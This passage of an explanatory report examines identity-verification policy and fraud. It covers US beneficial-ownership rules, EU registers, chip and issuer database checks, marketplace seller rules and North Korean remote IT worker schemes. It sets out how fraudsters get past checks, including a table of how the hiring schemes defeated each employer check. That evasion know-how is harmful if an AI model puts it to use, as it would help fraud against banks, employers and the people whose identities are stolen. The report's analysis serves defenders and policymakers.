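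Low use is still weak evidence that the reports were worthless. Only six federal law enforcement agencies had received access in the pilot phase, and companies formed before 2024 had until January 2025 to file. An investigator who searched for a company in the autumn of 2024 and found nothing might have searched before it filed.

### The critics' reply

Critics reply that the exemption leaves the law with almost no effect. Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) says more than 99% of the companies Congress meant to cover are exempt. It cites a case in which a drug-trafficking group used front companies in Massachusetts to receive and redistribute fentanyl. FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections* quotes the director of the National District Attorneys Association, who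 argues that the rule makes it harder for prosecutors to find the people behind shell companies.

The best objection to the rule is that it exempts companies formed in the United States, whoever owns them. The Treasury kept reporting for foreign companies because it considers foreign criminals the greater threat. But a foreign sanctions evader who forms a company in an American state has nothing to report, while one who registers his foreign company there must name himself. Forming a US company is easy, so the rule mainly affects people who do not think to form one.

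The exemption for US owners of foreign companies has a similar weakness. A foreign owner can stay out of the company's report by using a forged US driving licence to pass as American.

There are also limits to how far banks can fill the gap. In the bank experiment, about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. In February 2026 FinCEN reduced banks' duties, according to Morrison Foerster. Banks now need to identify a company's owners only when it opens its first account with them, when they learn something that casts doubt on earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN must also revise the underlying rule for banks. A company that never opens a US bank account may not face any ownership check.

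In May 2026, GAO (2026) concluded that the exemption might allow the risks from domestic shell companies to continue, because states vary in what they ask about owners. It also concluded that the Treasury had not identified steps to address the gaps. The Treasury disagreed with GAO's recommendations, according to MLex's *US GAO issues report on gaps caused by Corporate Transparency Act exemptions* (2026). New York has its own ownership disclosure law, but it took effect with a narrower scope than its drafters first intended (Pillsbury, 2026).

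The Treasury's exemption is a policy choice that the courts did not require, so a later administration could try to reverse it. *11th Circuit Upholds Corporate Transparency Act* (Leddy, 2025) reports that the appeals court found the Act to be a valid regulation of commerce and its reporting requirement "uniform and limited". The Supreme Court then left the Act in place, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

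### Deleting what companies had already reported

Deleting the data would make the policy harder to reverse. FinCEN plans to go through the database once and delete records of domestic companies and of anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because the record is linked to a US passport or driving licence. This would presumably also delete the records of foreign owners who filed with forged US licences.

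The states that sued in October want the court to stop the deletion and cancel both rules. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) warns that the records might include evidence of unsolved crimes and says the deletion is due by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the records.

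The Act appears to favour the states on this point. It requires FinCEN to keep ownership information on each reporting company for at least five years after the company ends, as the newsletter writer davidlopezkurtz points out in *Shall Be Maintained*. FinCEN could answer that an exempt company is no longer a "reporting company", so the duty no longer applies to it. A court would then have to decide whether an agency can escape a duty to keep records by redefining which companies the duty covers.

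FinCEN's final rule took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register, although a major rule must normally wait at least 60 days after publication. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) found that the exception FinCEN relied on does not apply. The same review reports FinCEN's estimate that the final rule saves about $233,000 more than the interim rule in the first year. Almost all of the savings came from the interim rule, so a 60-day wait would have cost businesses very little.

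### Public access and privacy in the European Union

The US database was confidential from the start, but a 2018 EU directive required member states to open their registers of companies' beneficial owners to any member of the public. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*, a case brought by people who objected to appearing in Luxembourg's public register.

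The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some intrusion on privacy. But it held that letting anyone look up an owner's personal details and financial interests went beyond what was strictly necessary, especially since people could copy the data and pass it on. It recognised that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in access. Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly closed their registers to the public.

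Directive (EU) 2024/1640 gave member states until 10 July 2026 to open their ownership registers to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, campaign groups, academics and people about to do business with a company. By 10 July 2027, member states must also give registrars the power to check what companies file, including by inspecting company premises.

From the same date, the EU regulation on banks' checks gives banks 14 days to report a discrepancy between the register and their own findings. The 2018 directive introduced an earlier form of this duty. Discrepancy reports can correct a register with little extra work, since banks already check companies. However, as in the example of the 10,000 applicants, most reports will concern honest companies with outdated entries unless banks learn about owners from someone other than the customer.

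Public access lets outsiders find errors, a practical advantage that tends to be missing from the privacy argument. Colliander could write about Donald Duck, and Shareflo could count overdue companies, because the British register is open. Nobody outside government could have done the same with the US database.

An open register gives impostors the names and details of real company directors. The UK reduces this risk by keeping directors' home addresses and full dates of birth private, though the WebFiling fault exposed them to logged-in users. Limiting access to people with a legitimate interest protects owners better, but journalists must apply first, and one checking a hunch about a single company may not bother.

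### Measuring accuracy and the effect on crime

Neither the UK nor the US figures show whether ownership registers reduce crime. In October 2024, before verification became compulsory, the UK government estimated that a fully verified register would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year. The estimate measures the value of corporate transparency, not the number of crimes prevented. FinCEN called its own estimates of the value of ownership reports partially speculative.

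Accuracy would be easier to measure. A registrar could draw 2,000 companies at random and have investigators establish who really controls each one, using bank records and interviews as well as filings. If 5% of the entries were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about one percentage point. The investigators could also record whether each false entry came from an invented person, a stolen identity, a front person or a clerical mistake. Identity verification should reduce the use of invented people and stolen identities, but leave the use of front people unchanged or increase it as fraudsters switch methods.

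The UK's phased introduction of identity verification offers a way to test its effect on crime. Existing companies had different deadlines over 12 months, depending on the date of their confirmation statement, which usually follows the anniversary of the company's formation. The month a company was formed should have little to do with whether it is a front for fraud. Researchers could therefore compare companies that had to verify early with similar ones that had to verify late, and count how many in each group appeared in banks' fraud reports during the months when only the first group had verified. The cleanest test would include only directors with a single company, because a director of several has to verify by the earliest of their deadlines.

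In the United States, researchers could compare the owners named in the reports companies filed in 2024 with the owners that criminal investigations later identified. The higher the rate of false names, the stronger the support would be for the Treasury's view, which its critics dispute, that the reports were of little use. The comparison would require the 2024 reports, which FinCEN intends to delete.

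## Checking with the issuer instead of reading the document

A bank that consults a company register relies on an official record instead of the customer's paperwork. It can also check passports, driving licences and payslips by confirming their contents with the state or employer that issued them. How well a forger can imitate a document then matters much less.

Some specialists think banks should already have made this change. ACAMS, a professional body for people who fight financial crime, quotes a participant in a 2025 roundtable who said documentary identification was becoming "essentially useless". That goes too far, since the best product in the DHS rally stopped more than 99% of counterfeits. ACAMS recommends checking customers' details against government registers and other authoritative data where the law allows. It expects this to make false identities more expensive but not to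 eliminate them.

### Reading the chip

Modern passports contain a chip that many phones can read at close range. It holds the printed details, the holder's photograph and a digital signature from the issuing authority. If the director of the bicycle company applied with her passport, the check would go like this:

1. She photographs the page with the machine-readable lines. The bank's app uses the details in those lines to unlock the chip.
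2. She holds the phone against the passport, and the app copies the chip's data.
3. The app computes a short code, called a hash, from each block of data. It compares these codes with a list on the chip that the authority has signed. Changing one letter of her name would change the code.
4. The app tests the signature with the authority's public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. A chain of certificates links that key to the issuing country.
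5. On many passports the app also sends the chip a random number, which the chip must process with a secret key that never leaves it. Somebody who has copied the data onto another chip lacks the secret key and fails.
6. Software compares her selfie with the photograph from the chip.

A forger can't pass the selfie match by putting his own picture on the chip, because changing the signed photograph invalidates the signature.

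Japan is making this kind of check compulsory. From April 2027, banks and credit card companies that open accounts remotely must read the chip in the customer's driving licence or My Number identity card, and may no longer accept photographs or photocopies, according to The Japan Times. The National Police Agency's reason is that forgeries have become hard to detect. Shigyo's *Amendment to the Enforcement Regulations of the Criminal Proceeds Act* (2025) notes that some postal methods will remain for low-risk transactions. Customers typically tap the card against a phone, according to the vendor Didit. A case study listed by Japan's Digital Agency describes a bank that opens accounts in as little as five minutes with the My Number card.

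The method doesn't work for anyone who lacks a document with a chip or a phone that can read it. American driving licences generally have no such chip, so a US bank would have to ask for a passport, which many of its customers do not own.

### Asking the issuer's database

A bank can also send the details printed on a document to the issuer and ask whether they match its records. Australia has run a national service for this, the Document Verification Service, since 2009. With the customer's consent, an approved organisation submits the details, a central hub passes them to the agency that issued the document, and the reply is "yes" or "no". According to the Attorney-General's Department's *IVS Newsletter* (2026), the hub stores no identity information, only a record of transactions for a limited period.

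Organisations used the service 133,140,077 times in the year to June 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2024–25*. That is nearly five checks per resident, and about 10% more than the 121,537,990 in the 2023–24 report. Private businesses made up 2,109 of the 2,228 users. These headline figures count requests, not "no" replies, so they don't measure how much fraud the service stops.

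Checking a document's details against the issuer's database catches an invented identity, however good the forged image is. It does much less against a stolen identity, because the Document Verification Service does not compare faces. Suppose a forger buys a scan of a real person's licence for $30 to $60, the range in SOCRadar's price index, and pays $15 for a forged version with his own photograph. The database confirms the details because they are genuine, and the selfie matches because the photograph is his, so only the document check on the forged card can stop him. The issuer check has raised his cost per attempt from $15 to between $45 and $75, though he can reuse the scan at other banks.

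Closing this gap requires comparing the applicant's face with the photograph the issuer holds. Australia's Face Verification Service does this, but only one government agency used it in 2024–25, for about 2.5 million checks, or one for every 53 document checks. The department expects to offer private businesses access later in 2026.

Australia can also block stolen documents through its Credential Protection Register, which stops a document from passing the online check but lets the owner keep using it for its main purpose, so a passport still works at the border. A new version will notify people when somebody checks a document they have enrolled, and let them control when it can be verified. The department planned to try the new version with 1,000 people in late 2026. The notifications would warn victims of misuse, unlike the American child whose number a fraudster used without the child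 being told.

### The US check on Social Security numbers

The United States has a narrower service, which the Social Security Administration describes in *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. A financial institution submits a customer's name, date of birth and Social Security number, along with the customer's signed consent. The agency replies "yes" or "no", identifies any detail that does not match, and indicates whether it has a record of the person's death.

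This exposes the usual kind of synthetic identity, because the borrowed number will not match the invented details in the agency's records, even if a credit bureau has a file on them. But a fraudster who steals the child's name and birth date along with her number gets a match. The signed consent does not stop him, because he signs it himself. The agency says the older version of its service does not verify identity, and Federal News Network reports that the agency gives a similar warning about the new one. If lenders used the service more, some fraudsters would probably switch from synthetic identities to stolen ones. SentiLink's figures moved in that direction in early 2026, but they do not show why.

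GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2024) found that the agency had spent about $62 million on the service and recovered $25 million in fees by September 2023, because fewer businesses took part than expected. Some users found the results difficult to interpret. The finances have since improved. The Social Security Administration's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) reports $16.1 million in fees for the 2024 financial year, above the roughly $14 million a year that GAO thought necessary, and projects 21 enrolled organisations making 68 million checks a year. A service provider can enrol on behalf of many banks, so the number of lenders using the service may be much higher than 21. In January 2026 the agency gave GAO a plan to open the service to organisations outside finance by June.

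Price is probably not holding lenders back now. The smallest subscription costs $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks, or 51 cents each at full use, and the largest costs about 3 cents per check. If 0.58% of applications use synthetic identities, as SentiLink estimates, a lender paying 51 cents spends about $88 for each synthetic application it checks. With initial credit limits around $12,000, the fee could be worth paying even if the service exposed only one synthetic identity in a hundred. The larger cost is probably sorting out honest customers whose records do not match, for example because they changed their name.

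### Credentials on a phone

A mobile driving licence or a digital identity wallet puts a signed credential on the customer's phone. When she enrols, the state checks who she is, the phone creates a secret key, and the issuer signs a file that combines her details with the matching public key. When she applies to a bank, the bank sends a random number and asks for the details it needs. She unlocks the phone and approves, and the phone signs the number with its secret key. The bank then checks the issuer's signature on the file and the phone's signature on the number. A thief with only a screenshot would fail this check because he would not have the secret key.

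This check establishes that the state issued the credential and that the details are those the state recorded. A bank that takes no selfie knows only that somebody could unlock the phone, so it is less certain that the credential belongs to the applicant. Some US states already issue mobile driving licences, but customers in other states still need another method.

EU countries must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, from Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development, lists banking and mobile driving licences among the planned uses. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. Gatis Ozols, Latvia's deputy state secretary for digital transformation, has since said that practically no country will meet it, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity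 wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission is still developing certification requirements.

*Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a vendor's tracker of 37 countries, gave a higher count on 26 October, with three wallets in production and eight in public pilots, but its entry for Denmark says the Danish app does not yet offer full wallet functions. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027. If most wallets arrive in the first half of 2027, banks will have at most a few months to connect to them before the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation applies in July.

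Many people in some countries already use electronic identities. The tracker lists nearly 10 million users for Poland's state app, about a quarter of the population, and 41.5 million registered users for Italy's SPID system. But Romania ranks last in the EU for use of electronic identification, even though it has offered an electronic identity since 2023 and a chipped identity card since 2025, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

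### Data from the bank or the employer

Payslips and bank statements have no chip, and no state database holds a copy for lenders to compare. The nearest equivalent is to get the data from the issuer. A lender sends the applicant to her own bank's login page. The bank confirms that she is its customer, asks what she agrees to share, and gives the lender a digital key that gives access to only that data for a limited time. The lender downloads the account holder's name and the transactions. Some payroll companies offer a similar connection for salary records.

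When a lender gets a document directly from the issuer, the applicant never handles the file, so she cannot edit it. In the loan-reviewer experiment, a lender that got the statements this way would have seen the original names.

EU and British law require banks to share payment account data with licensed companies when a customer asks. American lenders rely more on commercial agreements, and payroll access everywhere depends on which provider the employer uses. The method leaves out people who are paid in cash, do not bank online or have no account.

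Fetched data show that the payments happened, but not what they were for. A shell company can pay a front person a monthly "salary" that he sends back by another route. The lender would see real transfers from a real company for a job that does not exist. The lender could guard against this by asking the tax authority whether the employer reported the wages.

The table compares these checks on the four questions that a bank uses documents to settle.

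| Check | Did the named authority issue it? | Are the contents true? | Does it belong to the applicant? | Does the applicant control the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with selfie | Yes | They match the issuer's record | Yes, as far as the face match is reliable | Not tested |
| Document database without a face check | A document with these details exists | They match the issuer's record | Not tested | Not tested |
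| Social Security number check | Not tested | Name, number and birth date belong together | Not tested | Not tested |
| Credential on a phone | Yes | They match the issuer's record | The applicant can unlock the phone | Not tested |
| Bank or payroll data | The data came from the bank or payroll company | The payments happened | The applicant has the login | Not tested |

### What still gets through

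A front person passes every check in the table because her documents, face and phone are her own. Socure found that offenders are exploiting genuine identities, which suggests that some have already adapted. A bank can make renting an identity less convenient by asking for a new face match when the account makes a large payment, so that the front person has to be available each time.

An issuer can also be deceived. The driving licences that GAO's undercover investigators obtained in 2012 were genuine but carried false identities, so the issuer would have confirmed them to any bank that asked. The UK's identity checks on company directors can fail in the same way if an authorised agent accepts false papers.

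Deceiving the issuer of a digital credential is worth more to a forger than deceiving one bank, because one false credential works everywhere. At the earlier estimate of $1,705 per accepted forgery for the strictest check, accounts at ten banks would cost a forger about $17,000. If one false credential opened all ten, he could spend $10,000 on deceiving the issuer and still save money. Issuers therefore need stronger evidence than any single bank would. Australia, for example, is working to improve the birth and other records on which people's later documents depend. An issuer that discovers the fraud can, however, cancel the credential for all ten banks at once, which nobody can do with a forged picture.

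Account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of a genuine person's login, especially affects phone credentials and fetched bank data. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret key on the user's device, make takeover harder because the user has no password to type into a fake website. According to Biometric Update's *Data breaches of Australia’s health records drop 50% after passkey adoption*, reported breaches of the country's health record system fell by half in a year after the linked government login adopted passkeys. There were only 18 in 2024–25, so chance or some other change may explain much of the fall.

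The relay attacks that Das and colleagues describe are possible because reading a chip shows that a genuine chip replied, but not that the applicant was holding it. A relay needs access to a real document while the check is running, so relaying is harder to do thousands of times than copying an image. The applicant must also still pass the selfie match.

Central databases create a target that separate documents do not. Australia's document hub limits the damage from a breach by storing no identity information. The country's driving licence system for face matching, however, holds face templates, the measurements that software uses to recognise a face, in one place. If these were stolen, victims could not replace their faces as they could a licence number. The department reported no breaches or security incidents in 2024–25, which is reassuring about its routine security but weak evidence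 about the chance of a rare, large theft.

### Vietnam before and after

Vietnam has published fraud figures from before and after a change of this kind. Since 1 July 2024, an individual who sends more than 10 million dong (about $380) online, or exceeds a daily total, has had to pass a biometric check against the chip in an identity card or the state identity app, VNeID, according to Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Enhancing confidentiality and security for digital bank customers*. Banks also checked their existing customers against these sources. They had covered 162.9 million individual records by 26 June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam nears universal digital ID as biometric fraud controls tighten*.

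Soon after the rule took effect, Viet Nam News' *Fraudulent accounts drop by 72 per cent after biometric authentication campaign* reported that the number of accounts receiving fraudulent money had fallen about 72% from a seven-month average. VietnamPlus' *Nationwide banking data "cleanup" boosts digital payment security* reported a later comparison by the central bank, which put the drop at 52% from the level before July 2024 and found that fraud and theft cases involving individuals were down 59%. The smaller later drop could mean that criminals had adapted, although the two baselines may differ.

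Other measures probably also reduced fraud. State Bank of Vietnam's *Banking sector continues to promote its pioneering role in national digital transformation* describes a service that warns customers when they are about to pay a suspicious account. By August 2026 it had warned more than 4.9 million customers, of whom 1.6 million paused or cancelled their payments. That would reduce fraud even without chip checks. The figures also come from the institution that introduced the rule, and there is no comparison group.

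The rule covered only individuals, so criminals also moved to company accounts. Police in one province prosecuted five people for setting up more than 100 company accounts and selling them to criminals in Cambodia. Several banks now ask companies for face checks too. Viet Nam News' *An upheaval called biometric authentication* reported new forms of fraud within a month of the rule taking effect.

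The Vietnamese figures are therefore fair evidence that checking a customer against issuer data at the moment of payment reduces fraud, but weak evidence of how much. They provide little evidence about forged documents at account opening, because the rule applied to transfers. The central bank could learn more by comparing fraudulent transfers above and below the 10 million dong threshold. If the face check deters criminals, these transfers should have fallen sharply above that amount and clustered just below it, whereas a general warning service would reduce them on both sides of the threshold.

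Japan will offer a more direct test in April 2027. A bank there could compare how many accounts it later froze for fraud among those opened by photograph in the months before the deadline and those opened by chip afterwards. It should leave out the last few weeks before the deadline, when fraudsters may rush to use the old method.

### Privacy, exclusion and dependence on the state

A bank that queries a database reveals to the issuer, or at least to an intermediary hub, that somebody has checked this person's document. Over time, such queries could form a record of where people bank, rent and work. A signed credential avoids this, since the bank can test the signature without contacting the issuer. But businesses could still link a person's visits if she shows the same signature each time. Wallet designers can prevent that with single-use copies of the credential. EU law also forbids issuers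 from tracking how people use their wallets. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) asks whether the EU can build an untraceable identity across so many national versions.

Three months of transactions fetched from a customer's bank may expose their health, religion or politics. Consent is a limited safeguard when refusing means losing the loan. Fetching less data, such as a monthly income total instead of every payment, is a better safeguard.

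People without modern documents may lose access altogether. Vietnam's identity app has 102.1 million records but 71.5 million activated accounts, so about 30% of the people recorded, many of them presumably children, could not use it to identify themselves. VietNamNet's *Biometric deadline nears* reported that customers without synchronised biometric data would be blocked from online banking from January 2026 and would have to go to a branch. Smaller groups can have trouble with how a database records them. South Australia used to enter a dot as the surname of anyone with a single name, which could presumably cause a mismatch with other records.

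The usual reply is that digital identity will be optional. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) says in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that people may continue to use an identity card or Mobile-ID instead. The United Kingdom requires certified identity services to answer a survey on matters such as the evidence they accept, according to *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025*. The survey may encourage providers to accept more kinds of evidence, but it cannot count people who never tried to apply.

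Forgers can also use any alternative route the bank offers to people who don't use chips. Suppose 90% of 99,000 honest applicants switch to chips and the other 9,900 still send photographs, along with all 1,000 forgers. A document check that passes 13.79% of forgeries would let 138 through, as many as before the bank introduced chips. But forgers now make up 9% of the people sending photographs instead of 1%, so the bank can justify a stricter check on that group. The product that passes 0.88% of forgeries and refuses 3.15% of genuine documents would let nine forgeries through and refuse about 312 honest people, whom the bank could see in a branch. If everyone still sent photographs, the same product would refuse 3,119 honest people.

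Relying on the state also means that an official error, an outage or a political decision can cut somebody off from banking. States already issue the passports and licences that banks ask for, though. Banks can also check a chip or wallet without querying the issuer each time, so an outage need not stop the check. Accepting several credentials would protect customers further, provided that one ministry does not control them all.

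The check also relies on the honesty of the issuing state. A government can give its agent a genuine passport in a false name, with a valid digital signature and his real photograph, and a bank that reads the chip will find nothing wrong. For a customer from a country that does this, the bank needs evidence from a source other than that government, such as a record of past business with companies the bank already knows.

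## Sign-up checks on online platforms and AI services

A bank has to run KYC checks on every customer, and a single account can carry many thousands of dollars. An online marketplace, a freelance site or an AI service may have millions of users who each bring in a few dollars a month, and the law lets most of these businesses decide how much to ask. Every extra step at sign-up drives some customers away. Suppose 100,000 honest people start signing up for a service that asks for a passport and a selfie, and one in ten gives up rather than send a passport to a company they hardly know. The service loses 10,000 customers, about three times as many as the best document check in the DHS rally would have wrongly refused.

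A bank that lends to a synthetic identity bears the loss itself, whereas a marketplace that admits a false seller leaves much of the loss with the buyers. In the earlier example, a stricter check was worthwhile only if accepting a forgery cost more than about 20 times as much as refusing an honest applicant. If an honest seller is worth $200 to the marketplace and a false one cheats buyers of $5,000, the ratio is 25, which justifies the stricter check. But if the marketplace refunds only $1,000, a false seller costs it just 5 times as much as refusing an honest one, and it has no commercial reason to be strict.

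### What marketplaces must ask sellers

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires a marketplace to collect a trader's name, address and contact details, a copy of an identity document or an electronic identification, payment account details and any trade register number. The trader must also certify that it will sell only lawful goods. Before letting the trader sell, the marketplace must make its best efforts to assess whether the information is reliable, either by consulting free official databases or by asking for supporting documents. Consulting a database is close to checking with the issuer, but supporting documents can also be forged. The Act exempts small marketplaces and does not expect larger ones to carry out costly investigations.

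In the US, the INFORM Consumers Act took effect in June 2023 and covers only "high-volume" sellers of new goods. The statute defines these as sellers with at least 200 sales and at least $5,000 in revenue within 12 months, although Mondaq's *Temu Pays $2 Million in First FTC INFORM Act Enforcement Case* treats either threshold as sufficient. The marketplace must collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details, as Foley & Lardner's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement* explains. It then has ten days to verify them, and must show buyers the contact details once the seller's revenue passes $20,000, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*.

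These thresholds help dishonest sellers. Someone can sell 150 counterfeit handbags at $100 each, taking in $15,000, without becoming a high-volume seller. He can then open another account under a new name, which the law does not require the marketplace to check either. Under the European rule, he would at least need a document for each account.

There is little evidence on whether either law keeps false sellers out. The first federal enforcement case under the INFORM Act came in September 2025, more than two years after the law took effect. The shopping platform Temu agreed to pay $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction for Alleged Violations* (2025). The government alleged that Temu had not shown buyers enough information, such as sellers' addresses, and had not consistently given them the required ways to report suspicious activity.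 It did not allege that sellers had used false documents. The penalty equals the maximum fine of $53,088 for about 38 violations, which is small for a platform of Temu's size.

In July 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. The Commission relied partly on test purchases, which showed that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe baby toys and small electronics. The purchases are useful evidence about the goods but not about identity checks, because a trader can prove its identity honestly and still sell a dangerous toy.

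A regulator could test the identity rules by buying something from each of 500 randomly chosen sellers and returning it to the address on the listing. If 10% of the parcels came back undeliverable, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Some honest sellers will have moved, so investigators would have to follow up on the undeliverable parcels.

### Advertisers

Neither law requires an ordinary social network or search engine to verify everyone who buys an advertisement. The Digital Services Act requires each advertisement to show on whose behalf it appears, but that name is only as reliable as the platform's check.

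Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, called the estimate rough and too broad. According to the same report, Meta banned advertisers only if Meta's software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold.

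If the software's scores are accurate, such a cut-off protects honest advertisers very well. But about 90 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 90% would be fraudulent, and all 100 could keep buying advertisements. The false accept rate then depends mainly on how much revenue the company is willing to lose, and a better document detector would not change it.

### One man with thirteen jobs

Employers who hire remotely also check identity at sign-up, and they have more to lose, since a new employee gets a salary and a login to the company's systems. North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to earn money for the state by posing as people of other nationalities.

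Court records describe one such hire, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, who worked in a nail salon in Maryland. He told the FBI that a man had approached him through a mobile phone game and offered him money to use his identity (Gerut, 2025, *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs*). The man was in Shenyang, China, and prosecutors believe he was North Korean.

In January 2023 the man sent a technology company in Virginia a CV in Vong's name, with an invented degree and 16 years of invented experience. Somebody calling himself Vong then did well in an online interview with a senior developer. In March the real Vong joined a final video interview with the chief executive and held up his driving licence and US passport, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. The company sent Vong a laptop. He installed remote access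 software on it, and his partner did the work from China for about four months. The job was on software for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised Vong to receive a card for entering government buildings.

The documents were real and belonged to the man holding them, but the company wrongly assumed he was also the programmer. It had taken a screenshot in each interview and could easily have compared the two.

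The arrangement ended when the company applied for a security clearance for Vong and learned that he might have another job. After dismissing him, the chief executive showed his picture to the developer, who said Vong was not the man he had interviewed and worked with. Vong admitted to similar frauds against at least 13 companies, which paid more than $970,000 in salary.

### How helpers get past hiring checks

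Vong lent his own name, but most of the workers in these cases used stolen identities. Christina Chapman of Arizona helped workers who used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 US companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The companies sent laptops to her home, which she ran as what officials call a laptop farm, keeping the machines on so that the work seemed to come from the United States. Agents seized more than 90 laptops, many with notes showing the company and identity linked to each.

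Other helpers supplied supporting paperwork for the workers. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up shell companies to make the workers seem to belong to real American businesses, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Erick Ntekereze Prince ran a firm that offered employers "certified" IT workers, according to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. An employer that relied on his word was trusting a fraudster to check identities, much as the UK register depends on the honesty of its authorised agents.

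The Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* summarises an indictment alleging that the defendants used forged and stolen documents, including US passports with a real American's details. Some workers also altered their faces in interviews. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) cites an FBI warning about face-swapping in video interviews, and *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in interviews and a US laptop farm.

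Together, the documents, the video and the local helper cover every check an employer is likely to make.

| What the employer checks | How the schemes got past it |
|---|---|
| Identity document | A helper's genuine document, or a forged one with a real person's details |
| Background | The record of the real person whose name the worker uses |
| Interview | The skilled worker, sometimes with a false face, or a paid stand-in |
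| Drug test or fingerprints | The helper gives them |
| Delivery address and login location | The helper's home |
| Bank account for wages | An account belonging to a helper or a shell company |

Skadden lists a mismatch among an applicant's claimed home, identity document and delivery address as a warning sign. The three will match if a helper lends the applicant both his identity and his home.

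### What the schemes earned and what the helpers cost

The table lists figures from the criminal cases. The row on Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Paul Travis comes from the Justice Department's November 2025 announcement of their guilty pleas. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports the most recent case, which prosecutors have yet to prove.

| Helpers | US companies | Money earned | Identities used | Helpers' known pay |
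|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | Over $17 million | 68 stolen | Not stated |
| Wang, Wang and four others | Over 100 | Over $5 million | At least 80 stolen | Nearly $700,000 |
| Bostelle and Pena Carrillo (charged) | About 70 | Over $3 million | Stolen, with fake documents | Not stated |
| Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis | Not stated | About $1.28 million | Their own | At least $59,000 |
| Vong | At least 13 | Over $970,000 | His own | Not stated |
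| Prince and others | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | False and stolen | $89,000 (Prince alone) |
| Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | One stolen | $15,100 |

These schemes earned roughly $28 million over several years. Gerut cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year for the whole operation, so either only a small part of it has reached the courts or the estimate is too high. Court cases also leave out the applicants whom employers turned away. According to the IRS, the workers' attempts to get jobs at two government agencies mostly failed.

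In the four cases where the sums are known, helpers received between about 5% and 14% of the money. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a money mule kept 10%. Chapman's workers earned about $55,000 per company. Even against the strictest document check, an accepted forgery might have cost $1,705, or about 3% of that, and the cost of a $15 document would have been negligible.

PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks' Newest Insider Threat* (2026) reports the security vendor Cloudflare's claim that AI has cut the cost of building a false employee identity to near zero. That may be true of the CV and the passport image, but the schemes still paid tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a person with an American address.

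North Korean IT workers are also paying for more such help. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) warned that they were hiring Americans to appear on camera, verify identities and give fingerprints, and were looking for people short of money. The FBI attributes this to employers getting better at detection. If forged images were enough to pass hiring checks, the workers would have little reason to share their wages with more people.

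### Signs that do not depend on the document

Freelance platforms face the same problem with less information, since they may never meet the worker or send a laptop. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, managed as many as 871 proxy identities and sold or rented them to workers for use on such platforms, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. His customers got work at 40 US companies. A platform that checked each account separately would have seen what looked like an ordinary freelancer.

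IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), to which several governments contributed, lists warning signs that mostly come from comparing records. One identity document may appear on several accounts, or the name on the payment account may differ from the name on the profile. Accounts may share an internet address, change their bank details often, or stay logged in for improbably long hours. Only one of the nine signs for platforms, a document that seems forged or edited, requires anyone to judge an image.

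The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable and that strict controls can shut out honest applicants. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 remote applicants, 10 are false, and a sign such as hiding one's location appears in 90% of false applicants and 20% of honest ones. An employer that flags everyone with that sign would flag nine false applicants and 1,998 honest ones. If it flags only applicants with three such signs, and the signs occur independently, it would flag about seven false applicants and 80 honest ones.

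Eighty-seven people are few enough to interview a second time, though most of them would still be honest. The actual list would be longer because, in practice, the signs tend to occur together. A person who travels, for example, may both hide his location and use remote access software.

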